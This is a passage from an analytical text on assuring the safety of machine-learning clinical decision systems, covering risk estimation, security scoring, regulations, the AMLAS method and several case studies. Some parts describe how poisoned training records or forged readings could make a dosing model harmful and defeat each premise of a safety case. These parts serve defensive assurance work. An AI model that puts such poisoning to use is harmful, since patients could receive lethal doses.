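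The insulin overdose described earlier can kill, so its severity is easy to rate. Its probability is harder to estimate, and the usual methods stop working when someone might cause the overdose deliberately.

### P1 and P2

Analysts often divide the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm:

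probability of harm = P1 × P2

Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* gives the example of software that chooses one of five drugs for each patient, when 1 per cent of patients are allergic to drug A. The hazardous situation is that the software fails and wrongly chooses drug A. The probability that a failure leads to this situation (P1) is 0.2 if the failing software picks a drug at random and 1 if it always picks drug A. The probability that the situation then leads to harm (P2) is 0.01 in both cases, assuming that every allergic patient reacts. The probability of harm after a failure is therefore 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 if the software picks at random and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 if it always picks drug A.

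A person who controlled the failure and could read the allergy records would choose drug A only for allergic patients, so P1 and P2 would both be 1 for each patient targeted. The probability of harm would be 500 times that in the random case, although the software and the drugs are the same.

Splitting the probability into P1 and P2 is useful because engineers usually know about P1 and doctors about P2, and an attacker can change both. Some practitioners doubt that the split helps. In an online discussion, Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), O'Leary calls P1 and P2 a teaching device and points out that the annex of ISO 14971 containing them creates no requirements. A manufacturer may estimate the whole probability at once.

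### Random faults and systematic faults

ISO/TR 24971, ISO's general guidance on the standard, has separate clauses for hazardous situations that arise from systematic faults and those that arise from security vulnerabilities. The separation makes sense because "probability" means something different in each case.

Random faults come from wear or variation in manufacture. Some glucose sensors will fail in use, for example, and the manufacturer can divide the number of failures by the number of sensors and expect a similar rate from the next batch.

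A systematic fault is a mistake in the design or the code, so every copy of the system has it all the time, but it may or may not be triggered. In the Therac-25 accident at Yakima, the patient's safety depended on whether the operator pressed a button just as the counter returned to zero. In a learned model, the equivalent fault is a set of inputs for which the recommended dose is dangerously wrong. The probability of triggering it in ordinary use is the share of real inputs that fall in that set.

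Testing can put a limit on that share. If p is the probability of a dangerous dose and a developer tests n cases drawn at random from future patients, the chance of seeing no dangerous dose is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A test of 10,000 cases that finds no dangerous doses therefore supports the claim that p is below about 3 in 10,000. That rate would still allow 300 dangerous doses a day in a service that makes a million daily recommendations. The calculation depends on the test cases resembling future patients. Even so, developers of learned models have a better starting point than many programmers, because they usually have thousands of test cases already.

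The Johner Institute considers it possible to estimate the failure probability of conventional software to within an order of magnitude. It suggests that new software should fail in no more than about one use in 100 if the team followed good practice and tested nearly all the code, and that software with a record of service should fail at most a tenth as often. These are rules of thumb, but each probability band on a risk chart usually spans a factor of 100, so a rough figure may be enough to choose one. This is compatible with Leveson's objection that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, because a team might know roughly how often a program fails without knowing how often a particular undiscovered flaw will cause a failure.

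### The rule that software failure is certain

The IEC 62304 rule for choosing a safety class appears to settle how likely a failure is, because it sets the probability of a software failure at 1. This prevents the circular reasoning of a developer who justifies a lower class by claiming that failure is unlikely, when that claim relies on design work and testing that the lower class does not require.

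Many people have misread the rule as an estimate of how often software fails. The 2006 edition encouraged this, because it told manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of malfunction without making clear that the assumption had a limited purpose. Using that figure in a risk estimate makes almost any stand-alone software that recommends drugs look unacceptable. The 2015 amendment explicitly ties the assumption to the safety class, but according to the Johner Institute some auditors still read the rule the old way. The draft second edition that the Johner Institute reviewed keeps the rule, and manufacturers tend to overlook the explanation beside it.

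A failure that is certain to happen may still not cause harm. In the drug example, the probability of harm was only 0.2 or 1 per cent even though the software had already failed.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Several reasons support this view.

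A failure rate measured in tests on inputs from ordinary patients does not predict how often a model will fail when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose for one in a billion of the glucose histories that patients produce. At a million recommendations a day, this would happen by accident about once every three years. But an attacker who knew one such history and could feed it to the model would succeed every time.

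Attackers also adapt. If a manufacturer blocks forged radio messages, a determined attacker may try the cloud service instead, so past attack rates reflect defences that have since changed. The failures are also not independent. Sensors wear out one at a time, but a newly discovered weakness is present in every device of that type, so attacks can rise from zero to thousands without any warning in the earlier figures.

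Insurers can price the risk of theft and arson, which are also deliberate, because they have records of very many similar crimes, committed for motives that change slowly. No such record exists for attacks on learned clinical models. A team can still estimate a probability by judgement, but two competent teams could put the same attack in different cells of the chart, and neither could show that the other was wrong. An unsupported number can also look authoritative, as AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy did.

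A manufacturer must still account for attacks. The usability standard for medical devices classes sabotage by a user as "abnormal use", which a better screen or clearer instructions could not reasonably prevent. But van Vroonhoven notes that the manufacturer must still consider other kinds of protection.

### Scoring exploitability instead

Security engineers assess how hard an attack would be, which they call exploitability, instead of how likely it is. Two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, apply this approach to medical devices. AAMI TIR57 describes a security risk process that feeds into the safety process and draws on it. ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets requirements for managing security risk throughout a device's life, within the framework of ISO 14971. The FDA refers manufacturers to both documents and recommends assessing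 safety and security separately.

A widely used scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The analyst records whether an attacker can work over the internet or must be nearby, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether it needs an account on the system, and whether a user has to do something. Each answer has a fixed weight, and in version 3.1 the exploitability score is

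8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

A false glucose reading could reach the insulin system through a cloud service or by radio from close by. If neither route needs special conditions, an account or any action by the patient, the cloud route scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The radio route scores about 2.8, because 0.62 replaces the first 0.85. This order is sensible, because far more people can reach a server on the internet than can stand near a particular patient. But the weights come from expert judgement, not counts of attacks, so the scores don't show that the cloud attack is 1.4 times as probable as the radio attack.

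This makes it difficult to combine the score with a safety risk. Suppose a sensor fault has a one in ten million chance of killing a patient per day of use, and a radio attack with a score of 2.8 could also kill. Nobody can calculate which risk is greater, or their total, because the score is not a probability. Multiplying the score by a severity rating would rank security problems against each other, but the result could not go on the same chart as the sensor fault.

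A sounder way to connect the two is to assume that the attack succeeds, then use ordinary safety analysis to work out what happens to the patient. If someone forges the reading of 15 from the earlier example, the severity is fatal, and P2 is high if the patient follows the recommendation and nobody is there to help. The exploitability score then guides which controls to add and in what order. The FDA accepts something close to this. Before release, a manufacturer may assume the worst case for exploitability and add controls, or justify a lower assessment that holds for the device's whole life. The agency expects vulnerabilities to become easier to exploit as a device ages, and wants manufacturers to design out any that attackers are already known to be using.

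The worst-case assumption has drawbacks. If every potentially fatal vulnerability is unacceptable, however hard it is to exploit, the safest insulin system might be one with no radio link, and patients would have to type in every reading themselves. Security controls can also create new hazards. A phone that rejects unauthenticated readings blocks forged ones, but if it rejects a genuine reading by mistake, the patient gets no recommendation. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to check that controls for security risks do not introduce safety risks, and vice versa. It also asks them to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, but lets them choose the method.

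### What the published counts measure

The figure of over 80 per cent that Mitra and colleagues cite for data-acquisition problems is a share of adverse-event reports. It cannot give P1 without the number of times people used the devices, and it does not show how many of the errors were deliberate. Their finding that 11 of 15 devices were open to false data injection measures exposure, as does a study they cite that found 993 vulnerabilities in more than 966 medical devices from 117 vendors. Attack tools were publicly available for 160 of these vulnerabilities, about one in six, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

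Over 65 per cent of the manufacturers' public summaries that Mitra and colleagues read described no adequate security assessment, and none from before 2014 mentioned any security assessment. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at safety more broadly and found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment results for 496 of 691 devices (71.8 per cent). The FDA had received 489 adverse-event reports, covering only 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

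Ranking devices by such reports would be a mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* cites the Dario glucose monitoring system, which had 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of those turned out to be user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The FDA's database also doesn't make clear whether the learned model was involved in an event.

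None of this evidence documents a patient harmed by deliberate tampering with a machine-learning clinical model. Researchers have poisoned clinical models in experiments, but no patients were treated on the results. The FDA lists incidents of a different kind as background to its guidance, such as the WannaCry ransomware, which disabled hospital systems, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A patient who injects too much insulin after a forged reading looks the same in an adverse-event report as one whose sensor failed, unless somebody investigates the messages that carried the reading.

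### QRISK2

Accidental corruption is better documented than deliberate tampering. QRISK2 is a formula, fitted to patient records, that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. General practitioners in England used it when deciding whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. In April 2016 the software company TPP identified errors in the version built into SystmOne, its patient record system.

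The fault lay in the translation of diagnosis codes, not in the formula itself. The formula expected diagnoses in one coding system, SystmOne stored them in another, and the translation between the two contained mistakes. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* reported that, according to TPP, the tool had also lacked some codes before it was integrated. A letter to practices, reproduced in the GP magazine Pulse, explained that the scores could be wrong when the calculator filled itself in from the patient's record, but were right when a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details. The fault had lasted about seven years, since 2009.

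*Computer bug affects patients' medication doses* (Management in Practice, 2016) reports an estimate by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, that the bug could have affected 35 per cent of practices. Scores might have been too high or too low, but the MHRA judged the overall risk to these patients low. TPP expected that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their GP again.

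TPP estimated early on, before GPs had reviewed the patients, that very many patients may have had a wrong score but few would have been treated differently. This estimate applies only to accidental errors. Someone falsifying records on purpose could choose patients close to the threshold, where a small change in the score alters the treatment.

### Abbott's glucose sensors

On 24 November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers about some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear to measure glucose continuously. Internal testing had shown that certain sensors read too low. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Abbott Initiates Medical Device Correction in United States*.

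A falsely low reading leads to too little insulin. With the earlier dosing rule, a patient at 15 mmol/L whose sensor shows 10 gets enough insulin to fall by 4, and so falls only to 11 instead of 6. If the fault persists, the patient's glucose stays high. The patient may also eat sugar to correct a low that does not exist.

Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by 14 November 2025. The latest official figures, in the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, are 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. In February the FDA placed the recall in its most serious class. *FreeStyle Libre 3 Recall* (Singh, 2026) still gave the January totals in late April.

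These reports are associated with the fault, and the true toll could differ. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, repeats an NBC News report about a lawsuit by a man in Oakland, California, who gave his father sugary drinks after a low-glucose alarm. Paramedics then measured 551 mg/dL (about 31 mmol/L), and the father died the next day. The son alleges that Abbott left the death out of its count. No court finding has been reported.

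Because the fault was accidental, we can try to estimate its injury rate. Abbott attributed about 60 of the earlier injuries to the United States, HealthDay reported, and roughly 3 million affected sensors were in that country, which gives about one reported injury per 50,000 sensors. The total of 860 injuries can't be used here because it is worldwide. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because not every injury gets reported and not every sensor had been worn. It is still the kind of estimate intended in ISO 14971, but it would be useless for predicting what an attacker might do with the same sensors.

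### The Contec CMS8000

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. It has no learned model, but a clinical decision system could take its readings as input. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the monitor's software contained a backdoor, which here means a hidden way into the device and is unrelated to a model backdoor. The monitor could send patient data to an internet address fixed in its program and accept files from that address that replaced its own software. The address belonged to a university with no evident connection to the product. The FDA issued its own warning and knew of no injuries at the time.

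Claroty, a security company, examined the monitor and disagreed about the intent. The manual contained instructions for hospitals to give that same address to a server on their internal network, so Claroty thought careless design was the more likely explanation.

Whoever controlled the machine at that address could alter the monitor, whether or not the designer had planned this. The designer's intent affects how far a hospital should trust the manufacturer, but it makes little difference to how exploitable the monitor is. The weakness could be examined and fixed, whereas a probability estimate would depend on motives that outsiders could only guess at.

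### What regulators ask for

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that it made minor changes to the June 2025 version to match a new quality regulation. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security and to plan for vulnerabilities found after release. Cyber devices contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that many of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorised so far will meet this definition.

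The FDA recommends that manufacturers build a threat model, which identifies who or what could compromise the system and how to prevent it. It says they should assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or repeat messages. A threat model for the insulin system would therefore include the forged reading of 15 from the start. The amount of work depends on the security risk, which can differ from the software risk. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs little work, but one that feeds a safety-critical control loop needs much more.

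Manufacturers of cyber devices must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of every software component in the product. This helps them find devices that contain a vulnerable library. It would not show which hospital records a model was trained on, so it is little help against training-data poisoning.

The FDA addressed learned models more directly in draft guidance dated 7 January 2025, which lists data poisoning and model evasion (inputs crafted to make a model err) among the threats. The guidance appears not to have been finalized. The final version is on the second-priority list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, and the Congressional Research Service mentions no final version in its June overview. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, so manufacturers should check whether the guidance has since been finalized.

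The FDA has recognised CR515:2025, AAMI's report on threats to machine-learning models, since 19 February 2026. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the report covers 15 types of threat, including poisoned data, altered outputs and compromised software libraries. CR515 supplements SW96, so manufacturers can add these threats to a security assessment they already carry out. Hogan Lovells also reports a sharp rise in the FDA's questions about such threats, even for products whose only connection is a USB port.

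In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where relevant, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 deferred the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act placed medical devices in this second group. Article 15 sets no numerical limits for these properties, so each manufacturer has to turn "appropriate" into testable requirements.

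## Requirement: what a learned model is checked against

The hazard analysis of the insulin system produced constraints on its output, for example that no dose should take a patient's true glucose below 4 mmol/L. The manufacturer turns each constraint into a safety requirement and verifies the software against it. IEC 62304 assumes that every requirement has a part of the design that implements it and a test that would fail if that part were wrong. Reviewers can follow this chain in either direction to find requirements that have no test, which means verification is incomplete, and code that has no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

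The hand-written dosing rule follows the chain. Suppose the requirement is that the software recommends no correction when the reading is at or below the target of 6 mmol/L. One line of code subtracts the target from the reading and replaces any negative result with zero. The test enters a reading of 5.0 and passes only if the dose is zero. If a programmer reverses the subtraction, the program returns (6 − 5) / 2.5 = 0.4 units, the test fails, and the programmer knows which line to correct.

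A developer could apply the same requirement and test to a learned model. But if the model returned 0.4 units, no single line of code would be at fault. The dose comes from all the model's weights together, and no weight has a requirement of its own. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that it is hard to work out how to change a model that has failed a test. The developers can add data or adjust the training and try again, which may correct this dose but make others wrong.

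The requirement at the top of the chain is also weak. Nobody can write a requirement for every possible glucose history, so the training data specify, case by case, what the dose ought to be. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing detailed specifications with representative data sets. This is convenient when experts can recognise a right answer but can't state the rule behind it. It works worst for rare events, including serious accidents, because the data contain few examples of them. Anyone who alters the training records also alters part of the specification, so the model can match its specification perfectly and still be dangerous.

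### AMLAS and the NHS supplement

Hawkins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, propose to rebuild the chain from the hazards down. Their method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), takes the safety requirements of the whole system and follows them through six stages. A full application produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. For the insulin system, the stages might look like this:

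| Stage | What the team does | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the learned model must meet, given the system around it | When the reading is correct, the dose must not take glucose below 4 mmol/L. Other parts of the system deal with false readings |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates these into measurable terms, for both performance and robustness | At a correct reading g, the dose is at most (g − 4) / 2.5 units, or zero if g is below 4. Changing the latest reading by 2 mmol/L changes the dose by at most 0.8 units |
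| 3. Data management | Sets requirements for the data, then collects and validates three separate sets | The records include children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease |
| 4. Model learning | Trains several models, tests them on data kept out of training and logs the reasons for each choice | The log explains why the team preferred one model to another |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on difficult cases that its developers have not seen | Nights after heavy exercise, or histories with missing readings |
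| 6. Deployment | Tests the model on the real hardware and plans how to monitor it | The team repeats its tests on the phone |

The requirement in the second stage can catch a badly trained model without anyone having to understand its weights, but it protects patients from corrupted data only if its numbers come from a source other than that data. At a correct reading of 15, the limit is (15 − 4) / 2.5 = 4.4 units. The ordinary rule recommends 3.6 units and passes. The model from the earlier example, which had learned from mislabelled records that insulin is half as strong as it is, recommends 7.2 units and fails. If the team had estimated the strength of insulin from those same records, it would have used 1.25 instead of 2.5, the limit would have been 8.8 units, and the dose of 7.2 units would have passed.

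Translating a safety requirement into a measure that suits a model can also lose part of its meaning. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames from within 80 metres, falsely detect one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then combine all three requirements into one score, which must be at least 0.90. A model could reach that score by doing very well on two requirements and badly on the third, so they have to show from measured distances that 0.90 is enough for each. They list the choice of precise measures among the open questions of their method.

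In the third stage, AMLAS asks for data with four properties:

- The data are relevant if they resemble the conditions of use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a model for X-rays in British hospitals should learn from the types of machine those hospitals own.
- They are complete if they cover the range of conditions. This soon becomes impossible to achieve in full. For 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are already 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations.
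- They are accurate if the values and labels match the truth. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels.
- They are balanced if no important group is too small. DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury learned from data in which 93.6 per cent of the patients were male.

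Tampering makes data inaccurate, so it falls under AMLAS's guidance on data accuracy. AMLAS also lets a security requirement count as a safety requirement if it affects the safety of the output. To check accuracy, it suggests reviewing how people collected the data, having experts look at a sample, and using several sources. These are good defences against honest mistakes, but none of them prompts the team to consider who could have altered a record and why.

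England's National Health Service publishes *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, for manufacturers who apply AMLAS to clinical products. It asks them to involve clinicians in describing the care pathway, setting the requirements, judging the data and testing the installed system. It also warns that a model may perform well overall and still be unsafe because it fails on rare conditions. If 5 of 1,000 test patients have a rare form of a disease and the model misses only those five, its accuracy is 99.5 per cent. The guidance on data covers drift and bias but not tampering.

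Even a careful team will miss some requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a hazard its designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, which would still have met a requirement for correct diagnoses.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers have tried this approach on past records of patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat the accompanying low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much to give and when. The AI Clinician, a model published in 2018, recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It learned by reinforcement learning from the records of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, the American database mentioned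 earlier, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to this model. They had no agreed standard of correct treatment on which to base requirements, so they asked clinical experts for decisions that would be obviously dangerous. The experts settled on four scenarios, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries, and central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates whether the patient has too little or too much fluid. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

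| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | The highest dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
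| D | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid already retained | The highest dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The team then retrained the model with an extra penalty of 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios. They found the figure of 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the model's behaviour. Finally, they compared the clinicians' recorded decisions with the recommendations of the two models at the same 984,269 decision points:

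| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The retrained model therefore made 12 per cent fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians made unsafe decisions. The study shows that a team can express a clinical hazard as a condition that a computer can check, then change a model's behaviour by training it against that condition, though nobody has published even these steps for most clinical models.

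The retrained model still made 18,929 unsafe recommendations. A penalty doesn't rule a decision out, so the model still recommends it when the predicted later reward outweighs the penalty. If the requirement had been never to leave a blood pressure below 55 untreated, the retrained model would probably have failed. Festor and colleagues did not set an acceptable number of unsafe decisions, so the model could neither pass nor fail.

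The evidence for the improvement is also weaker than it looks. The team used the same four scenarios to penalise the model and to score it, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The result provides little evidence about dangers outside the list, such as giving rapid fluids to a patient with heart failure, which Festor and colleagues say a finished product would have to cover. The counts also come from the training data, so they show that the model learned to avoid some penalties on cases it had already seen. A separate set of patients might give a different result.

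The thresholds are open to dispute too. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have no clear definition of low blood pressure and that central venous pressure is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. They partly addressed this by repeating the comparison between the clinicians and the original model over a range of blood-pressure thresholds. The model made significantly fewer unsafe decisions in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not significant. Their statistical test treats every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

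Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably sound. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need an unusually high blood pressure, and a dying patient may have asked for no further treatment. The team tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but expected that some remained. Those records inflate the count of unsafe decisions by clinicians and give the model misleading training data about untreated low blood pressure.

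The policy values need similar caution. They estimate the total reward patients would have earned under each way of treating them, based on records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. A value of 99.5 is not a survival rate, and the drop to 90 doesn't show that treatment got worse, because the retrained model's score includes the new penalties. Festor and colleagues report a very narrow spread around these values (89.2 to 90 for the retrained model), but it reflects only which records were in the sample. It doesn't account for anything the records leave out, such as a doctor's reason for withholding a drug. The team did not assess whether the decisions it called safe led to better outcomes.

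The published counts of clinicians' unsafe decisions in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Festor and colleagues do not explain the difference, though some decisions could fall under two scenarios. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

The scenarios are vulnerable to data corruption because each depends on a recorded measurement. If a monitor recorded a pressure of 70 when the true value was 50, an untreated patient would not match scenario A, so the team would not penalise the decision in training or count it in the results. Festor and colleagues left AMLAS's data-management stage out of this study and referred readers to the model's original publication for it.

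### A diabetes predictor with missing data

*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead. Its model predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension, for example over the next six months. A patient wrongly classed as low risk may miss treatment and have a heart attack or stroke, while one wrongly classed as high risk may take unnecessary drugs that have side effects.

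The model learned from more than 42,000 rows of records from Bradford, in the north of England, with one visit per row. The database had over 14,000 types of entry, and a typical type was missing more than half of its values because clinics recorded different things and patients skipped appointments. The team cut the 14,000 types to 20 and filled the gaps by imputation, which means estimating missing values from those present. The simplest form uses the average of the recorded values. If the recorded body mass indexes are 22, 28 and 40, a fourth patient gets 30, even if the true figure is 41. The team used a more elaborate method, in which a second learned model predicts each missing value from the patient's other data.

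They then applied HAZOP guidewords to the flow of data into training, using body mass index as the example because the model relied on it most. Using "No", they identified ethnic groups that were absent from the records, including groups with a higher inherited risk of hypertension. Using "Part of", they identified missing measurements, where the imputation method could worsen predictions for very heavy or very light patients. Using "Early", they identified measurements that were out of date by the time of the diagnosis. Each finding can become a requirement for the data. For example, the last could become a requirement that every body mass index used in training date from within six months of the diagnosis.

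This is a practical way to connect a gap in a database with an injury to a patient, which a test score can't do. Its effect is harder to judge because Ryan Conmy and colleagues report no accuracy figures from before or after any of the measures they propose. Some of the measures would also be difficult to carry out. The team suggests that an expert review the database by hand, but concedes that its size would require some automation. They also want to show clinicians similar patients from the training data, which raises confidentiality problems.

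Imputing missing results can also hide information, because it makes a patient's record look complete. The team's clinical adviser pointed out that a missing result may itself be a warning, since the patient might have stayed away because of another illness.

The team's choice of what to analyse was circular, because it depended on data that might themselves be corrupted. The team ranked the 20 types of data by training a model on the records with their gaps already filled, then studied the top-ranked type. If corruption had weakened the apparent link between body mass index and hypertension, the team would have analysed a different type of data. The team did check that the ranking was medically plausible, which would catch a gross distortion. Simple checks can also find impossible values, such as a negative body mass index. But as Ryan Conmy and colleagues say, these checks cannot compensate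 for data that are plausible but wrong. A person tampering with records would aim to produce such data.

### The safety case for an artificial pancreas

By this point a manufacturer has requirements, data checks, training logs and test results, and someone has to decide whether together they show that the system is safe. A safety case sets out the reasoning. It starts with a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that also shows the context in which a claim holds, the assumptions behind it and the reason for dividing it that way.

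In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) built a safety assurance case for an artificial pancreas. This device is more automated than the insulin system described so far. A sensor measures glucose, a learned model predicts future levels, a control program calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it without waiting for the patient.

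Their main claim is that the controller, meaning the predictor and the control program together, is safe and effective. They divide this into two claims. The first is that the control program doses safely if the glucose predictions are accurate, and the second is that the predictor is safe and effective. Engineers can then examine the control program by ordinary methods, and all the difficulties of machine learning fall under the second claim. The drawback is that an error in the predictor leaves both claims unsupported.

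Bagheri and colleagues require the predictor's average error to stay below a limit that experts choose. An average can hide rare, dangerous errors. An error of 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L) could kill, but if one prediction in a thousand is wrong by that much, it adds only 0.18 mg/dL to the average. Bagheri and colleagues therefore add requirements from physiology: meals raise glucose, exercise and insulin lower it, insulin takes time to act, and glucose can change only so fast. They check such properties on a neural network by formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for a whole range of inputs instead of testing examples. Paterson and colleagues caution that these proofs need too much computing for many of the large networks in industrial use.

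Requirements of this kind are a promising answer to corrupted training data, because doctors know the physiology independently of the data. However, their wording affects which errors they catch. A model that had learned to treat insulin as half as strong would still predict that insulin lowers glucose, so it would meet a requirement that checks only the direction of the change. Another requirement on the list is that glucose must change by more than a certain amount within a certain time after a dose. If one unit should lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L and the minimum predicted fall is set at 2 mmol/L, a model that predicts a fall of 1.25 mmol/L fails.

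The list also shows how easily a requirement can be wrong. As printed, one item has the controller infuse additional insulin while glucose is below target, which could kill the patient. This is presumably a slip that a doctor would notice at once, but a program that followed it exactly would pass verification. Bagheri and colleagues assume that medical experts have already examined the requirements for the control program, and do not discuss them further.

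They also assume that the sensor and the pump are safe, and they do not develop the claim that the model remains safe once installed in the device. Their case therefore barely covers a false glucose reading or a damaged model file. They state these omissions openly, and the diagram shows which claims still lack support.

### Defeaters

A safety case can look complete and still be wrong, so engineers look for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument may fail even though its evidence is genuine. A defeater may contradict a claim directly, cast doubt on a piece of evidence, or show that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. For example, "the test patients were all adults" is a defeater for the claim that a model is safe for children, however good the test results were.

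Suppose a manufacturer claims its insulin model never recommends a dangerous dose when the reading is correct. An AMLAS argument would support this claim with roughly six premises. Now suppose someone at one of the hospitals that supplied the records altered a few of them, making insulin appear weaker in a certain kind of patient.

| Premise | Usual evidence | How the altered records could defeat it |
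|---|---|---|
| The safety requirement is correct | Experts review it | The team estimated the strength of insulin from the same records, so the limit on the dose is too high |
| The data are accurate | Experts check a random sample | The sample contains none of the altered records, or they look plausible |
| The data are relevant, complete and balanced | The team counts patients by age, sex and condition | The alterations leave these counts unchanged |
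| The model meets the requirement on the developers' test data | A low error and no dangerous doses | The test answers contain the same alterations, so a dangerous dose counts as correct |
| It meets the requirement on separate verification data | A second team chooses difficult cases | The second team obtained its cases from the same hospital |
| Monitoring will reveal problems after release | Software compares new inputs with the training data | The patients and their readings are ordinary, and only the dose is wrong |

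In the case of the second row, if 50 of 100,000 records are false and experts check 500 at random, there is about a 78% chance that their sample contains no false records. Checking more records helps only if the experts can recognise a false one.

One person can make all six premises fail by changing one set of records. More evidence that depends on those records would not strengthen the safety case. The manufacturer needs independent evidence, such as a value for insulin's strength taken from a clinical study, or verification cases from an unconnected hospital. It could also compare the training records with the originals in the hospital's files, provided nobody has altered those too.

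Without such evidence, an honest team narrows the claim in its safety case. It might claim that the model is safe provided that the records from a named hospital are authentic, and list their authenticity as an assumption. A regulator or buyer can then ask what supports that assumption. The method's usefulness depends on somebody thinking of the defeater, and a team that has spent years on a product may not be the best judge of how it could fail.

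### IEC PAS 63621 on data management

IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), also known as IEC PAS 63621, appeared in March and is the first IEC document for medical device makers devoted to the data behind a learned model. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that IEC withdraws after four years. It requires activities and records for data from planning and collection to disposal, roughly as IEC 62304 does for software.

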